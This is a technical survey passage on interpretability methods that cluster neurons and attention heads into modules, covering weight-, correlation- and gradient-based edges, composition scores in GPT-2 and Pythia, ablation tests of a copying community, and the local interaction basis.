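In the same networks, Hod and colleagues compared edges defined by absolute weight with edges defined by the squared rank correlation between two neurons' activations before the ReLU, measured across a set of images. Squaring removes the sign, so two neurons that always move in opposite directions get a strong edge. Correlation edges can join neurons in the same layer or in distant layers, whereas weight edges join only neurons in adjacent layers.

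The correlation edge uses data, but it is not an interaction edge, because two neurons that respond to the same part of an image can correlate even if neither affects the other. The study therefore compares weights with co-activity and does not show how well gradient or ablation edges would have performed.

The networks ranged from MNIST classifiers to public ImageNet models. For each edge type, the researchers clustered either the whole network or each layer together with its neighbours, using 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet ones. They then split the clusters by layer and compared each group with 19 random sets of the same size from that layer.

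There were four tests:

- Overall accuracy loss: how much accuracy the network loses when the group is disabled.
- Uneven class losses: how much that loss varies between image classes. A group that handles one class should hurt that class most.
- Visualisation score: how strongly a single image, optimised for the purpose, can excite the whole group.
- Output certainty: whether that image makes the network confident about one class.

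Each test pools all the groups in a network. A pass means that more groups scored high than chance would predict, so the results do not show what share of individual clusters passed. The following totals count passes across network types and clustering methods at the study's corrected significance threshold.

| Test | Weight edges | Correlation edges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy loss | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
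| Uneven class losses | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Visualisation score | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Output certainty | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Neither edge type is better overall. Correlation edges did slightly better on three of the tests, but Hod and colleagues describe the advantage as weak and inconsistent. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, disabling an average weight-based group did somewhat more damage, relative to random sets, than disabling an average correlation-based one, a surprisingly good result given that weight-based edges use no data.

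Correlation edges had their clearest advantage in the visualisation score for VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. On a scale where 1 means no difference from random sets, correlation-based groups averaged 1.33 and 1.38 under the two clustering methods, while weight-based groups averaged 0.87 and 1.01. However, this test is biased towards correlation edges almost by construction, because groups score well when their neurons can all be strongly active on one image, and correlation edges put together neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

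A partition can also pass the test with a poor average score. In the same VGG networks, clustering the whole network by weight passed the accuracy test with a p-value of $4 \times 10^{-8}$, but its average score was 0.68, well below that of random sets. A few groups were very damaging to remove, and many were less damaging than a random set. Such a partition is useful to someone looking for capabilities mainly as a way to find candidates to investigate.

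The class tests failed almost completely, which is harder to dismiss. The damage from disabling a group was usually no more uneven across classes than the damage from disabling random neurons. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups are coherent with respect to input features but not class labels. That is plausible for early layers, which detect edges and textures that help in recognizing every class, but it also means that the lesions did not show what any group was for.

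Redundancy could more simply explain some of the passes. If several neurons do the same job, either edge type will tend to group them, and disabling all the copies does more damage than disabling a random set that leaves some intact. Hod and colleagues reply that correlation edges should detect such copies better than weights, yet did not reliably produce more important groups. They also trained VGG networks without dropout or weight penalties, which should contain fewer copies. The average accuracy-loss score rose under all four methods, for instance from 0.68 to 1.03 when they clustered the whole network by weight.

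One experiment did link clusters to a recognisable function. The researchers trained MLPs on images of two digits side by side, labelled with the last digit of their sum. Under both edge types, almost all clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and random sets of neurons were less selective. This is weaker evidence for weight edges, because the pixels are also nodes in the graph. Neurons with large weights from the left-hand pixels will tend to join those pixels' cluster, so the result partly reflects the weights used to form the clusters.

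### What carries over to transformers

Filan points out in the thesis that the clusterability results cover only image classification. Hod and colleagues recommend using their methods to screen a network for groups worth closer study; the methods do not identify the subtask that a group performs. The original edge definition does not transfer directly to transformers, because researchers must use virtual weights there, and some of these are interference.

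When edges are computed from data, the clusters still depend on which measure defines the edges. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al., 2022) grouped hidden units using measures based on either the network's inputs or its outputs. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar clusters, but the clusters from input-based measures had little in common with those from output-based measures.

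Later studies moved to language models and also changed the edges. Wang clusters GPT-2's attention heads using their weights, but not the weights' raw size. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) returns to MLP neurons and uses data. It selects the neurons with the highest gradient-based attribution for each prompt, joins pairs that are repeatedly selected together, and clusters the graph with the Leiden method. These edges record joint importance, so they are closer to the correlations of 2021 than to one neuron's effect on another. The paper's lesion test is more specific, however. It uses prompts held back from the clustering to check whether each cluster is necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction, within a certain subset of layers. As a check on the attributions, the top 40 neurons for arithmetic prompts included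 between 60.7% and 93.3% of the arithmetic neurons that earlier research had identified.

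## Weight alignment without scale: the communication map of GPT-2 and Pythia

Dividing a virtual weight by the lengths of the two vectors that produce it removes their scale and leaves only their alignment. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced a score of this kind for attention heads in 2021. Wang has since computed such a score for every head and neuron in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, and calls the result a communication map. In six of the models, Wang also clustered the heads and tested one cluster by ablation.

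### Composition scores and coupling coefficients

An earlier attention head can affect a later one by changing its queries, keys or values. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Copying depends on K-composition. Suppose a text contains "New York" and later "New". At "York", a previous-token head writes that the preceding token was "New". At the second "New", an induction head attends to "York" because its key contains that information, and copies "York". This works only if the induction head's keys read the directions that the previous-token head writes.

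The composition score measures the overlap by multiplying two matrices. For K-composition they are the writer's $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and the reader's $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which compares queries with keys:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\|W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\|}{\|W_{QK}\|\,\|W_{OV}\|} .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}$, and V-composition uses the reader's own $W_{OV}$. Wang puts any reading matrix $R$ and any writing matrix $W$ into the same formula and calls the result the coupling coefficient:

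$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|} .$$

$C$ runs from 0 to 1. For two neurons, $R$ and $W$ are single vectors, and $C$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between them.

Doubling $R$ doubles both the numerator and denominator of the fraction, so $C$ stays the same. The neuron rescalings described earlier therefore don't change $C$. In the three-unit example where rescaling moved $h$ from one cluster to the other, both edges have $C = 1$ at every scale. Mixing a head's internal dimensions has no effect either, because $C$ uses only the products $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^\top W_K$.

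### Strong and weak directions

A head reads and writes along many directions, some much more strongly than others. Wang shows that $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl} .$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its $k$-th input direction, $q_l$ is the share of the writer's squared weight on its $l$-th output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between those directions. Suppose two heads use the same two perpendicular directions, and the reader has 90% of its squared weight on the first. If the writer has 80% on the first, then $C^2 = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. If the writer has 80% on the second instead, $C^2$ falls to 0.26.

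The coefficient also has a known chance level: randomly rotating either side gives a mean $C^2$ of exactly $1/d$, however the head distributes its weight. The squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed one, and $C^2$ is a weighted average of such terms. In GPT-2 small, the chance level is 1/768, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

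Wang also derives the variance, so each pair's distance from chance can be measured in standard deviations. In untrained models, only 2–3% of head pairs are more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many are that far below. In trained GPT-2 small, the figures for K-composition are 55% above and 34% below. In a pair below chance, the directions one head writes to and the other reads from are closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. During Pythia's training, the strong alignments appear within the first thousand steps, and most of the below-chance alignment develops later.

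Dividing by the norms removes a matrix's overall scale but not the relative strengths $p_k$ and $q_l$. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, regard this as a flaw. They folded GPT-2 small's layer-normalization gains into the reading weights and centred the writing weights, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Only 16 of the 60 strongest composition-score edges (20 per channel) remained among the strongest afterwards, compared with 57 of 60 for their own measure, the projection kernel. The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines between the 64-dimensional spaces that two heads use, so it does not depend on these strengths. In the example with two directions, it would give the maximum score in both cases.

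This instability is less of a problem for Wang, who folds and centres all weights before computing anything, but it means that scores from raw and folded weights are not comparable. TransformerLens, a library that many researchers use to load models, folded weights by default until 2026, so two versions of it can produce different edges for the same model.

Ignoring strength also has a drawback, because a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its main one. To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues used heads that earlier research had linked to indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They ranked head pairs by each measure and checked how often the top pairs contained these heads. The average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.395 for the projection kernel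 and 0.265 for the composition score, while a random ranking would score roughly 0.25. Their main experiments use the original weights, so this comparison does not test the folded version.

Neither measure accounts for connections that have no effect when the network runs on the data. In the earlier network with crossed weights of $-3$, the crossed edges have $C = 0.95$ and the matched ones $C = 0.32$, so the wrong clusters still score higher.

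### From couplings to communities

In GPT-2 small, 47% of head pairs are more than two standard deviations above chance, so being above chance is too weak a criterion for drawing edges. Wang therefore compares each pair with others that have the same type of composition and the same number of layers between them. A pair becomes an edge if its $C$ is far enough above the group's median, with a threshold meant to keep false edges to at most 5%. Of 28,512 candidates (9,504 head pairs, each with three channels), 1,051 pass.

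This procedure assumes that real connections are rare within each group. If most heads three layers apart communicated, the method would treat that as normal and draw few edges between them. The clustered graph also discards most of what $C$ measures. It links two heads with strength 1, 2 or 3 depending on how many of their channels passed, regardless of the margin.

In GPT-2 small, 133 of the 144 heads form one connected graph with 717 links. The Louvain method divides them into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity of $Q = 0.283$. Each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers, so the communities are not just blocks of neighboring layers, which the method can produce in a deep image classifier.

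A $Q$ of 0.283 is weak evidence of communities, because algorithms that maximise $Q$ find positive values in random graphs too. Standard approximations put the best score for a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 equal links at about 0.27 to 0.28. The partition's stability is more convincing, because random graphs tend to have many dissimilar partitions with similar scores. Wang ran Louvain ten times with different random seeds and got five communities in nine of them. Agreement with the first run averaged 0.84 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical partitions and 0 means chance agreement.

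The community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's main induction heads, which were grouped together in every run. Wang had identified these five separately, using their attention on repeated text. The community also contains the previous-token head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11), which has the strongest K-composition with each of them. It also includes two of the three heads that copy the correct name in indirect object identification, so the community may serve copying in general.

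### Freezing the copying community

Wang tested this community with the protocol described at the start, freezing heads and measuring how well the model still copies random tokens. The table gives the share of copying lost. The last column gives the rise in prediction error on ordinary text, in nats. Prediction error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

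| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying lost | Median of random sets | Added error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

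Freezing the whole community raises the error on the repeated block from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, close to the 12.41 on the first block, so the repetition hardly helps any more. The most damaging of the five random sets reduced the model's copying by 4.9%.

The five induction heads were easy to find from their behaviour, so the best evidence for the clustering is the row without them. Freezing the 25 heads in that row together reduces copying by 72.9%, but freezing L4H11 alone reduces it by 1.9%, and freezing the other 24 reduces it by 13.5%. Other heads apparently compensate when one part is missing, and the community contains enough of these backups that freezing all 25 heads stops the compensation. Testing heads one at a time would have missed most of the backups.

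The ablation is less selective as a way of removing a capability. The added error of 0.51 nats on ordinary text lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 40%. Some of this drop presumably comes from the loss of copying, since ordinary text repeats names and phrases, but the experiment cannot separate that from general damage. Ablating the whole community instead of only the five induction heads removes another third of the copying and makes the added error more than five times as large.

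### Replication in other models

Wang repeated the test in five more models. The table gives both kinds of random control: sets matched by layer, which may include some of the community's own heads, and sets matched only by size, which include none.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random, matched by layer | Random, outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
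| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium gives the clearest result. Freezing its five main induction heads barely reduces copying, but freezing the community, an eighth of all heads, removes almost all of it. Pythia-160m also supports the clustering, though its community contains only three of the five induction heads. In GPT-2 large, the loss of more than 100% means the model predicts the repeated block worse than the first. Its error on ordinary text also rises by 4.8 nats, which is severe general damage. GPT-Neo is uninformative because freezing random sets of heads does almost as much damage, and Wang does not count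 it as evidence.

The results for Pythia-2.8B are harder to interpret. Half of the heads in its layer-matched controls (222 of 443) come from the community, which could explain why freezing those controls removes 90.5% of copying. Freezing 443 of the 581 heads outside the community removes only 2.9%, so the boundary does separate heads that matter for copying from heads that don't. However, the heads frozen in this test do not match the community's depth. The community also contains 43% of all heads, which is too many to help an engineer understand the model one part at a time.

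The main limit is that Wang ablated one community per model and chose it because its function was known. The other four communities in GPT-2 small have no established function. Induction is also among the best-understood circuits in transformers, and it depends on strong direct connections between heads, which favours a method based on weight alignment. Results could differ for capabilities that depend more on MLP neurons, such as recalling facts.

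### Neurons and shared directions

The map also covers neurons, although Wang did not cluster them. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs in which one neuron can write to another in a later layer. If their directions were random, about 14 pairs would have $C$ of at least 0.2, but 140,927 do. Wang calls the 2,066 pairs with $C$ of at least 0.5 "wires".

On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests that most of the strongest alignments are not dormant interference weights, but correlation alone does not prove that the connections are in use. Only about one in 300,000 neuron pairs is a wire, so the result is not evidence about ordinary pairs.

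An ablation gives more direct evidence. Wang ranked neurons by total coupling into the five induction heads and froze the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons. GPT-2 small lost 19.5% of its copying, compared with a median of 0.1% for random sets, and the error on ordinary text rose by only 0.11 nats. Freezing the top 100 did almost nothing. In Pythia-160m, freezing the top 1,000 removed 37.1% of copying, compared with 5.1% for random sets, and raised the error on ordinary text by 1.42 nats. Ranking neurons by their weights did identify ones that matter for copying, but the effect is spread thinly over hundreds of them.

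Wang also pooled the couplings to find directions in the residual stream that many heads use, then selected the two of the ten most widely used directions that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. Deleting these two at every layer removed between 82% and 96% of copying in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, while deleting two random directions did almost nothing. This result is less specific than the community result, because the error on ordinary text also rose, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 in the Pythia models. A model with that much added error is about as bad as one that guesses tokens at random, so its failure to copy is weak evidence about copying. The Pythia version also needs activations to estimate which directions carry position.

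These couplings all describe channels that the weights make possible. Finding out whether a channel carries anything on a given input requires a method that runs the model, such as attribution graphs.

### Communities drawn from activity

Other researchers have grouped units into communities by their activity on data. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, recorded how strongly each head focused on a single token in 2,000 texts, then marked the head as above or below its own median for each text. The edge between two heads is strong if one head's mark helps predict the other's, given the marks of all other heads. Like the 2021 correlation edges, these edges measure shared activity, not one head's effect on another.

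Xu clustered the heads and then removed a promising cluster by setting its output to zero. On ordinary text, removing ten heads from OLMo 1B lowered the accuracy of its next-token predictions from 27.8% to 10.4%. Removing nine from Pythia 1B lowered it from 27.9% to 21.1%, with almost no change in average error. Removing random sets of the same size slightly reduced the error in both models. But the random heads came from any layer, whereas the clusters were in the first two layers of OLMo and the first four of Pythia, so these results may only show that early heads matter more.

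Two further tests, on a synthetic copying task, did take the random heads from the same layers as the clusters. In these tests, the clusters' effect on prediction error was only about two standard deviations larger than that of the random sets. OLMo also got just 1% of the answers right before any ablation, so its result is weak evidence about copying.

The most useful result is a failure on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Xu grouped the texts by which MLPs they used and, in one group, found clusters of attention heads that matched known head types better than chance. But removing the selected 22-head cluster improved the model's predictions, and did so more on the other texts than on those that had produced the cluster. A cluster can therefore be statistically sound even when the model predicts that data better without it.

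The clusters also changed with the input. Within the same model, the clusters from ordinary text had little in common with those from the synthetic task, with adjusted Rand indices between 0.00 and 0.15. A weight graph is the same for every input, so it may miss groupings that matter only on particular text.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, compare communities based on activity with a true measure of interaction. They link individual coordinates of the residual stream whose values correlate across 1,000 texts, then find communities with a version of the Leiden method. They do this in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Separately, they compute each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of gradients from every input coordinate to every output coordinate. The communities account for more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes do.

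However, the same was true of every layer in an untrained OLMo, where the effect was larger than in any trained model. Agreement between correlations and interactions therefore comes partly from the architecture and is not evidence of learned capabilities without an untrained baseline. But in the final OLMo, coordinates linked to several communities had a larger effect on the layer's output in 24 of 32 layers, compared with none before training. In Gemma, the relationship was reversed in 13 of 42 layers, mostly early and middle ones.

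None of these studies clusters the same units of one transformer under both weight edges and interaction edges. Fernando and Guitchounts compare correlations with gradients but cluster only the correlations. Wang and Xu both cluster heads and ablate the result, but they use different models, and one fixes heads at their average while the other sets them to zero. Wang's test is more specific because it measures a named capability and matches the controls by layer where possible. The weight-based community in GPT-2 small is therefore better supported than any of Xu's clusters, but this does not show that weight edges would outperform interaction edges in the same test on the same model.

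## The local interaction basis: choosing units by how they interact

The studies so far took heads or neurons as their units and looked for ways to weigh the edges between them. Another approach is to choose units that need few edges. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq and colleagues) sets out a theory for doing this. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) turns the theory into a method, which gave simpler graphs of small networks but failed on language models.

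### Parameters that are free to change

The theory starts from the fact that some parameters can change without changing the network's outputs, as when one rescales a ReLU neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that trained networks have many more such freedoms than the architecture guarantees. These freedoms hide the network's structure, because a graph drawn from the parameters reflects many arbitrary choices.

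To count the freedoms they use singular learning theory, which relates how well a model generalises to the shape of the loss around its parameters. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings with a loss below $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. In the simplest case, $N_{\text{free}}$ of a network's $N$ parameters have no effect and the loss rises quadratically in the others, so that

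$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}(N - N_{\text{free}}).$$

The effective parameter count is then twice $\lambda$. The loss here is the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's, because two different functions can have the same training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues also keep $\epsilon$ small but finite, since a trained network contains some noise that doesn't need to be explained.

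They identify three sources of freedom:

- **Dependent activations.** Suppose a unit computes $b = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$, and $a_2 = 2a_1$ on all the data. Only $w_1 + 2w_2$ matters. Weights of $(1, 1)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(-97, 50)$ all give $b = 3a_1$, though their weight edges are completely different. One such dependence frees one parameter for every unit in the next layer.
- **Dependent gradients.** Suppose the rest of the network uses $b_1$ and $b_2$ only through their sum. One can then add any amount to $b_1$ and subtract it from $b_2$ with no effect on the output.
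- **Neurons that fire together.** If two ReLU neurons are on for exactly the same inputs, one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights, within limits that keep both on for those inputs. A group of $n$ such neurons can give up to $n^2$ free parameters. With $n = 1$, this is the rescaling of a single neuron. Attention heads with identical attention patterns allow similar mixing.

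Removing a freedom might also remove edges. In the example of dependent activations, $(3, 0)$ works as well as $(1, 1)$, so one can disconnect $a_2$ from $b$. For fully connected ReLU networks, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a construction that removes at least one interaction for each parameter freed by dependent activations or by neurons that fire together. But the construction needs exact dependencies, and real activations are only approximately dependent. They therefore propose a different method for practical use, but they have no general proof that it makes the interactions as sparse as possible.

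### Why connections between modules should add logarithmically

The theory also gives a reason to expect modules. If two parts of a network are not connected, a change to one that doesn't raise the loss remains harmless whatever happens in the other, so the free directions of the two parts add up. Free directions that interact count for less. With a loss of $w_1^2 w_2^2$ and both weights at zero, changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero but changing both raises it, so the two apparent free directions count as one.

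Connecting the modules adds constraints, because a harmless change in the first module must now also preserve every value that the second module reads from it. Singular learning theory predicts that training favours solutions with more freedom, so training should favour modules with few connections, other things being equal. However, this argument assumes that the connecting weights are fixed, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a task may have many more non-modular solutions than modular ones.

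To compare weak and strong connections, they ask how much freedom each one removes. A connection of weight $w$ changes the loss by an amount proportional to $w^2$, so it is negligible once $w$ falls to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Between $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and 1, it removes a share

$$1 - \frac{2\log w}{\log \epsilon} = \frac{\log (w/\sqrt{\epsilon})}{\log (1/\sqrt{\epsilon})}$$

of the freedom that a connection of weight 1 would remove. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a connection of weight 0.1 removes half as much as one of weight 1. Two connections of weight 0.1 therefore tie modules together as much as one of weight 1, even though their weights add up to only 0.2. This assumes that the connections impose independent constraints and that each would remove the same amount at full strength. Bushnaq and colleagues offer it as a rough starting point.

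### Building the basis

A basis is a choice of axes for a layer's activations, and each axis becomes a unit. The local interaction basis (LIB) deals with dependent activations and dependent gradients but does not use neurons that fire together. Bushnaq and colleagues first rewrite the network as a sequence of layers, each depending only on the one before. For a transformer, this means including the residual stream in every layer's activations. They then work backwards from the last layer, in two steps per layer.

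The first step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The method subtracts the average activation, rotates the axes to these directions and drops any direction with almost no variance, which removes dependent activations. It then rescales the remaining directions to a variance of 1 (whitening), so that the second step can rotate the axes freely without making the new units correlated.

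The second step uses the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients from each whitened direction $\tilde f_j$ in the current layer to each unit $\hat f_i$ that the method has already chosen in the next layer:

$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial \hat f_i^{\,l+1}}{\partial \tilde f_j^{\,l}}(x), \qquad M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal D}\sum_i J_{ij}(x)\,J_{ij'}(x).$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset. The eigenvectors of $M$ are the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix. They become the new axes, ordered by how strongly each affects the next layer. The method drops directions with almost no effect and multiplies each remaining one by its singular value. The full transformation is

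$$\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, (D^{1/2})^{+}\, U\,(f - \bar f),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average activation, $U$ and $D$ hold the principal directions and their variances, and $V$ and $\Lambda$ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $M$. The superscript $+$ means inverting the non-zero entries and leaving the zeros.

Take a layer with two whitened principal components, $u$ and $v$, and a next layer with units $y_1 = u + v$ and $y_2 = 2u - 2v$. In the PCA basis, both sources connect to both targets, which makes four edges. The eigenvectors of

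$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 \\ -3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

point along $u - v$ and $u + v$, with eigenvalues 8 and 2. After scaling, the new units are $2(u - v)$ and $u + v$. Each equals one target and has no effect on the other, so only two edges remain. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that this happens at every layer of a purely linear network. A nonlinear network has a different Jacobian on each input, and no single rotation need simplify all of them.

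They also show that the basis does not depend on the original axes in an earlier version that uses gradients of the final output. If any invertible linear change is applied to a layer's activations and compensated for in the next weights, the units stay the same up to sign, provided that $M$ has no repeated eigenvalues. The original and rescaled versions of a ReLU neuron would therefore produce the same graph. The scaling by singular values also sets the scale of hidden targets, which was arbitrary for the simple gradient edges discussed earlier.

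### Why integrated gradients

The edge from unit $j$ to unit $i$ in the next layer is an integrated gradient. If $F_i$ is the function that computes unit $i$ from the whole current layer, its attribution to $j$ on input $x$ is

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = \alpha f(x)} d\alpha .$$

The path here is a straight line from zero to the actual activations. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post by the same group, justifies the choice with five requirements:

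- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- **Completeness:** the attributions to all sources add up to the target's value, measured from the baseline.
- **Sensitivity:** a source that the target does not depend on gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a target is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- **Consistency under a change of coordinates:** if one rotates the axes so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis gets all the credit.

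*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* had already used the first four requirements to attribute a network's output to its inputs. Those four requirements do not fix the path from the baseline to the activations, and the earlier example of two sources suppressing each other's targets showed how much the path matters. The coordinate requirement is meant to fix the path. A path that bends away from the straight line passes through directions that the activation vector does not contain, and for some target those directions receive credit.

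The argument has a gap, because it assumes that only path methods can satisfy the first four requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to counterexamples for neural networks. We can repair the argument by also requiring that no attribution be negative when moving from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that integrated gradients are the only method to satisfy each of several other sets of axioms.

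The method can miss interactions even though it is unique. In the earlier example, the straight path misses the mutual suppression, and its score of zero satisfies completeness because the targets are also zero. One reader of the post argued that no sensible attribution method can provide completeness, and the reply was that scores without some such limit hardly count as attributions.

The choice of baseline is another weak point. Zero and the average activation both seem natural, and Apollo Research had no principled way to choose between them. One problem with the average is that passing one layer's average activation forward generally does not produce the next layer's average.

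Another reason to use integrated gradients was that they take less computation than ablation. Between two layers of $d$ units, they need a number of backward passes proportional to $d$, while ablation needs about $d^2$ runs. With ReLU neurons, the gradient is constant along the line from zero, so Bushnaq and colleagues skip the integral and evaluate the gradient once, at the actual activations. They found this accurate enough for GELU too. The edge in such layers is the activation times the gradient.

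### From edges to modules

A single input cannot show which units a network reuses. The coordinate requirement makes this plain: on one input, the direction of the activation vector explains everything, so every input would define its own unit. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore average over the data by taking the root mean square:

$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal D} A_{ij}(x)^2}.$$

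The method squares attributions before averaging them so that positive and negative values don't cancel. In a transformer, it first sums the source's contributions from all token positions, then averages the squares over the target's positions as well.

Bushnaq and colleagues check which edges matter by ablating them. Removing the edge from $j$ to $i$ takes two passes through one layer. In the first pass, they set $j$ to zero and keep only the resulting value of $i$. In the second, they leave $j$ unchanged and keep the values of all the other units in $i$'s layer. The combined values then go through the rest of the network. They remove edges from weakest to strongest and search for the smallest number of remaining edges that preserves performance. This number is low only if interactions are sparse and the edge scores correctly rank the edges by importance.

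The weakest edge they need to keep sets a cutoff $E_{\min}$. The Leiden method then looks for clusters with high modularity in a graph with edges

$$\mathcal E_{ij} = \log\!\left(\frac{E_{ij}}{E_{\min}}\right).$$

The logarithm can change the clusters. In the earlier graph of two triangles joined by a bridge of strength 10, a partition that put the two bridge units together had higher modularity than the partition into triangles. With a cutoff of 0.1 and logarithms to base 10, the triangle edges have strength 1 and the bridge has strength 2. The triangle partition now has the higher modularity, with $Q = 0.25$ against 0.125. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the other partition again scores higher, at 0.16 against 0.08, so the result depends on how much performance the researchers choose to preserve.

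### Modular addition

The first test used a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Such models are known to represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Adding two numbers then means adding angles, which wrap around just as the remainders do. If the method works, each cluster should handle one frequency.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points, and all five reached 100% accuracy. They compared the LIB with the PCA basis, using integrated-gradient edges in both, and counted how many edges each model needed to stay above 99.9% accuracy. Across the attention layer, the LIB required fewer edges than the PCA basis in all five models. Across the MLP layer, the LIB required fewer in three models and more in two. One model needed 133 LIB edges across the attention layer and 82 across the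 MLP layer.

The LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that vary but have no effect. Among the first 25 units between the attention and MLP layers of each of the five models, Bushnaq and colleagues counted a total of 14 apparently irrelevant units in the PCA bases and three in the LIBs. However, the LIB units were not clearly easier to interpret. Across the five models, 74 of the leading LIB units had at least 90% of their variance in a single frequency term, compared with 68 PCA units, but that advantage came entirely from one model. In the other four combined, PCA led 63 to 61.

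The correct clusters for this task are known in advance, and the clustering recovered them poorly, matching the frequencies well in only one example. In that example, the modules mostly separated frequencies 36, 38 and 49, but Bushnaq and colleagues had picked the simplest of the five models and lowered Leiden's resolution parameter from 1 to 0.5. The other models gave less clear modules, and the team concluded that the clustering was unreliable.

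### An image classifier

The second test used small MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. The LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers in all five networks. In the network studied most closely, keeping 25 edges between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. There are about 3,600 possible edges between the hidden layers. The networks may have had little structure to find, though, since their accuracies were only 46.6% to 48.4%, compared with 41% for a linear classifier on the pixels.

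One chain of strong edges did lead to a recognisable function, telling animals from vehicles. At each layer, a single LIB direction captured most of this distinction, while PCA spread it over several. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the separation by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random example of one category above a random example of the other. The direction in the final layer scored 0.932, close to the whole network's 0.946.

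The category explained only 54% of the direction's variance, so the direction might also have had a second function. To test this, its value on each image was replaced with the average for the image's true category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some gain is expected because the replacement gives the network part of the answer, but it also erased everything else the direction carried, and that other information evidently did more harm than good. This is the clearest case in which the interaction graph led to the discovery of a capability, though the discovery came from following strong edges by eye, not from clustering.

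### GPT-2 small and TinyStories

On GPT-2 small, the LIB did not work as designed. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the edges across an attention or MLP layer while raising the loss by less than 0.1 (an increase of 0.1 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 10%). But with 768 units on each side, even 5% of the edges is about 30,000. The PCA basis gave similar figures. The LIB was somewhat sparser in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the differences were noisy.

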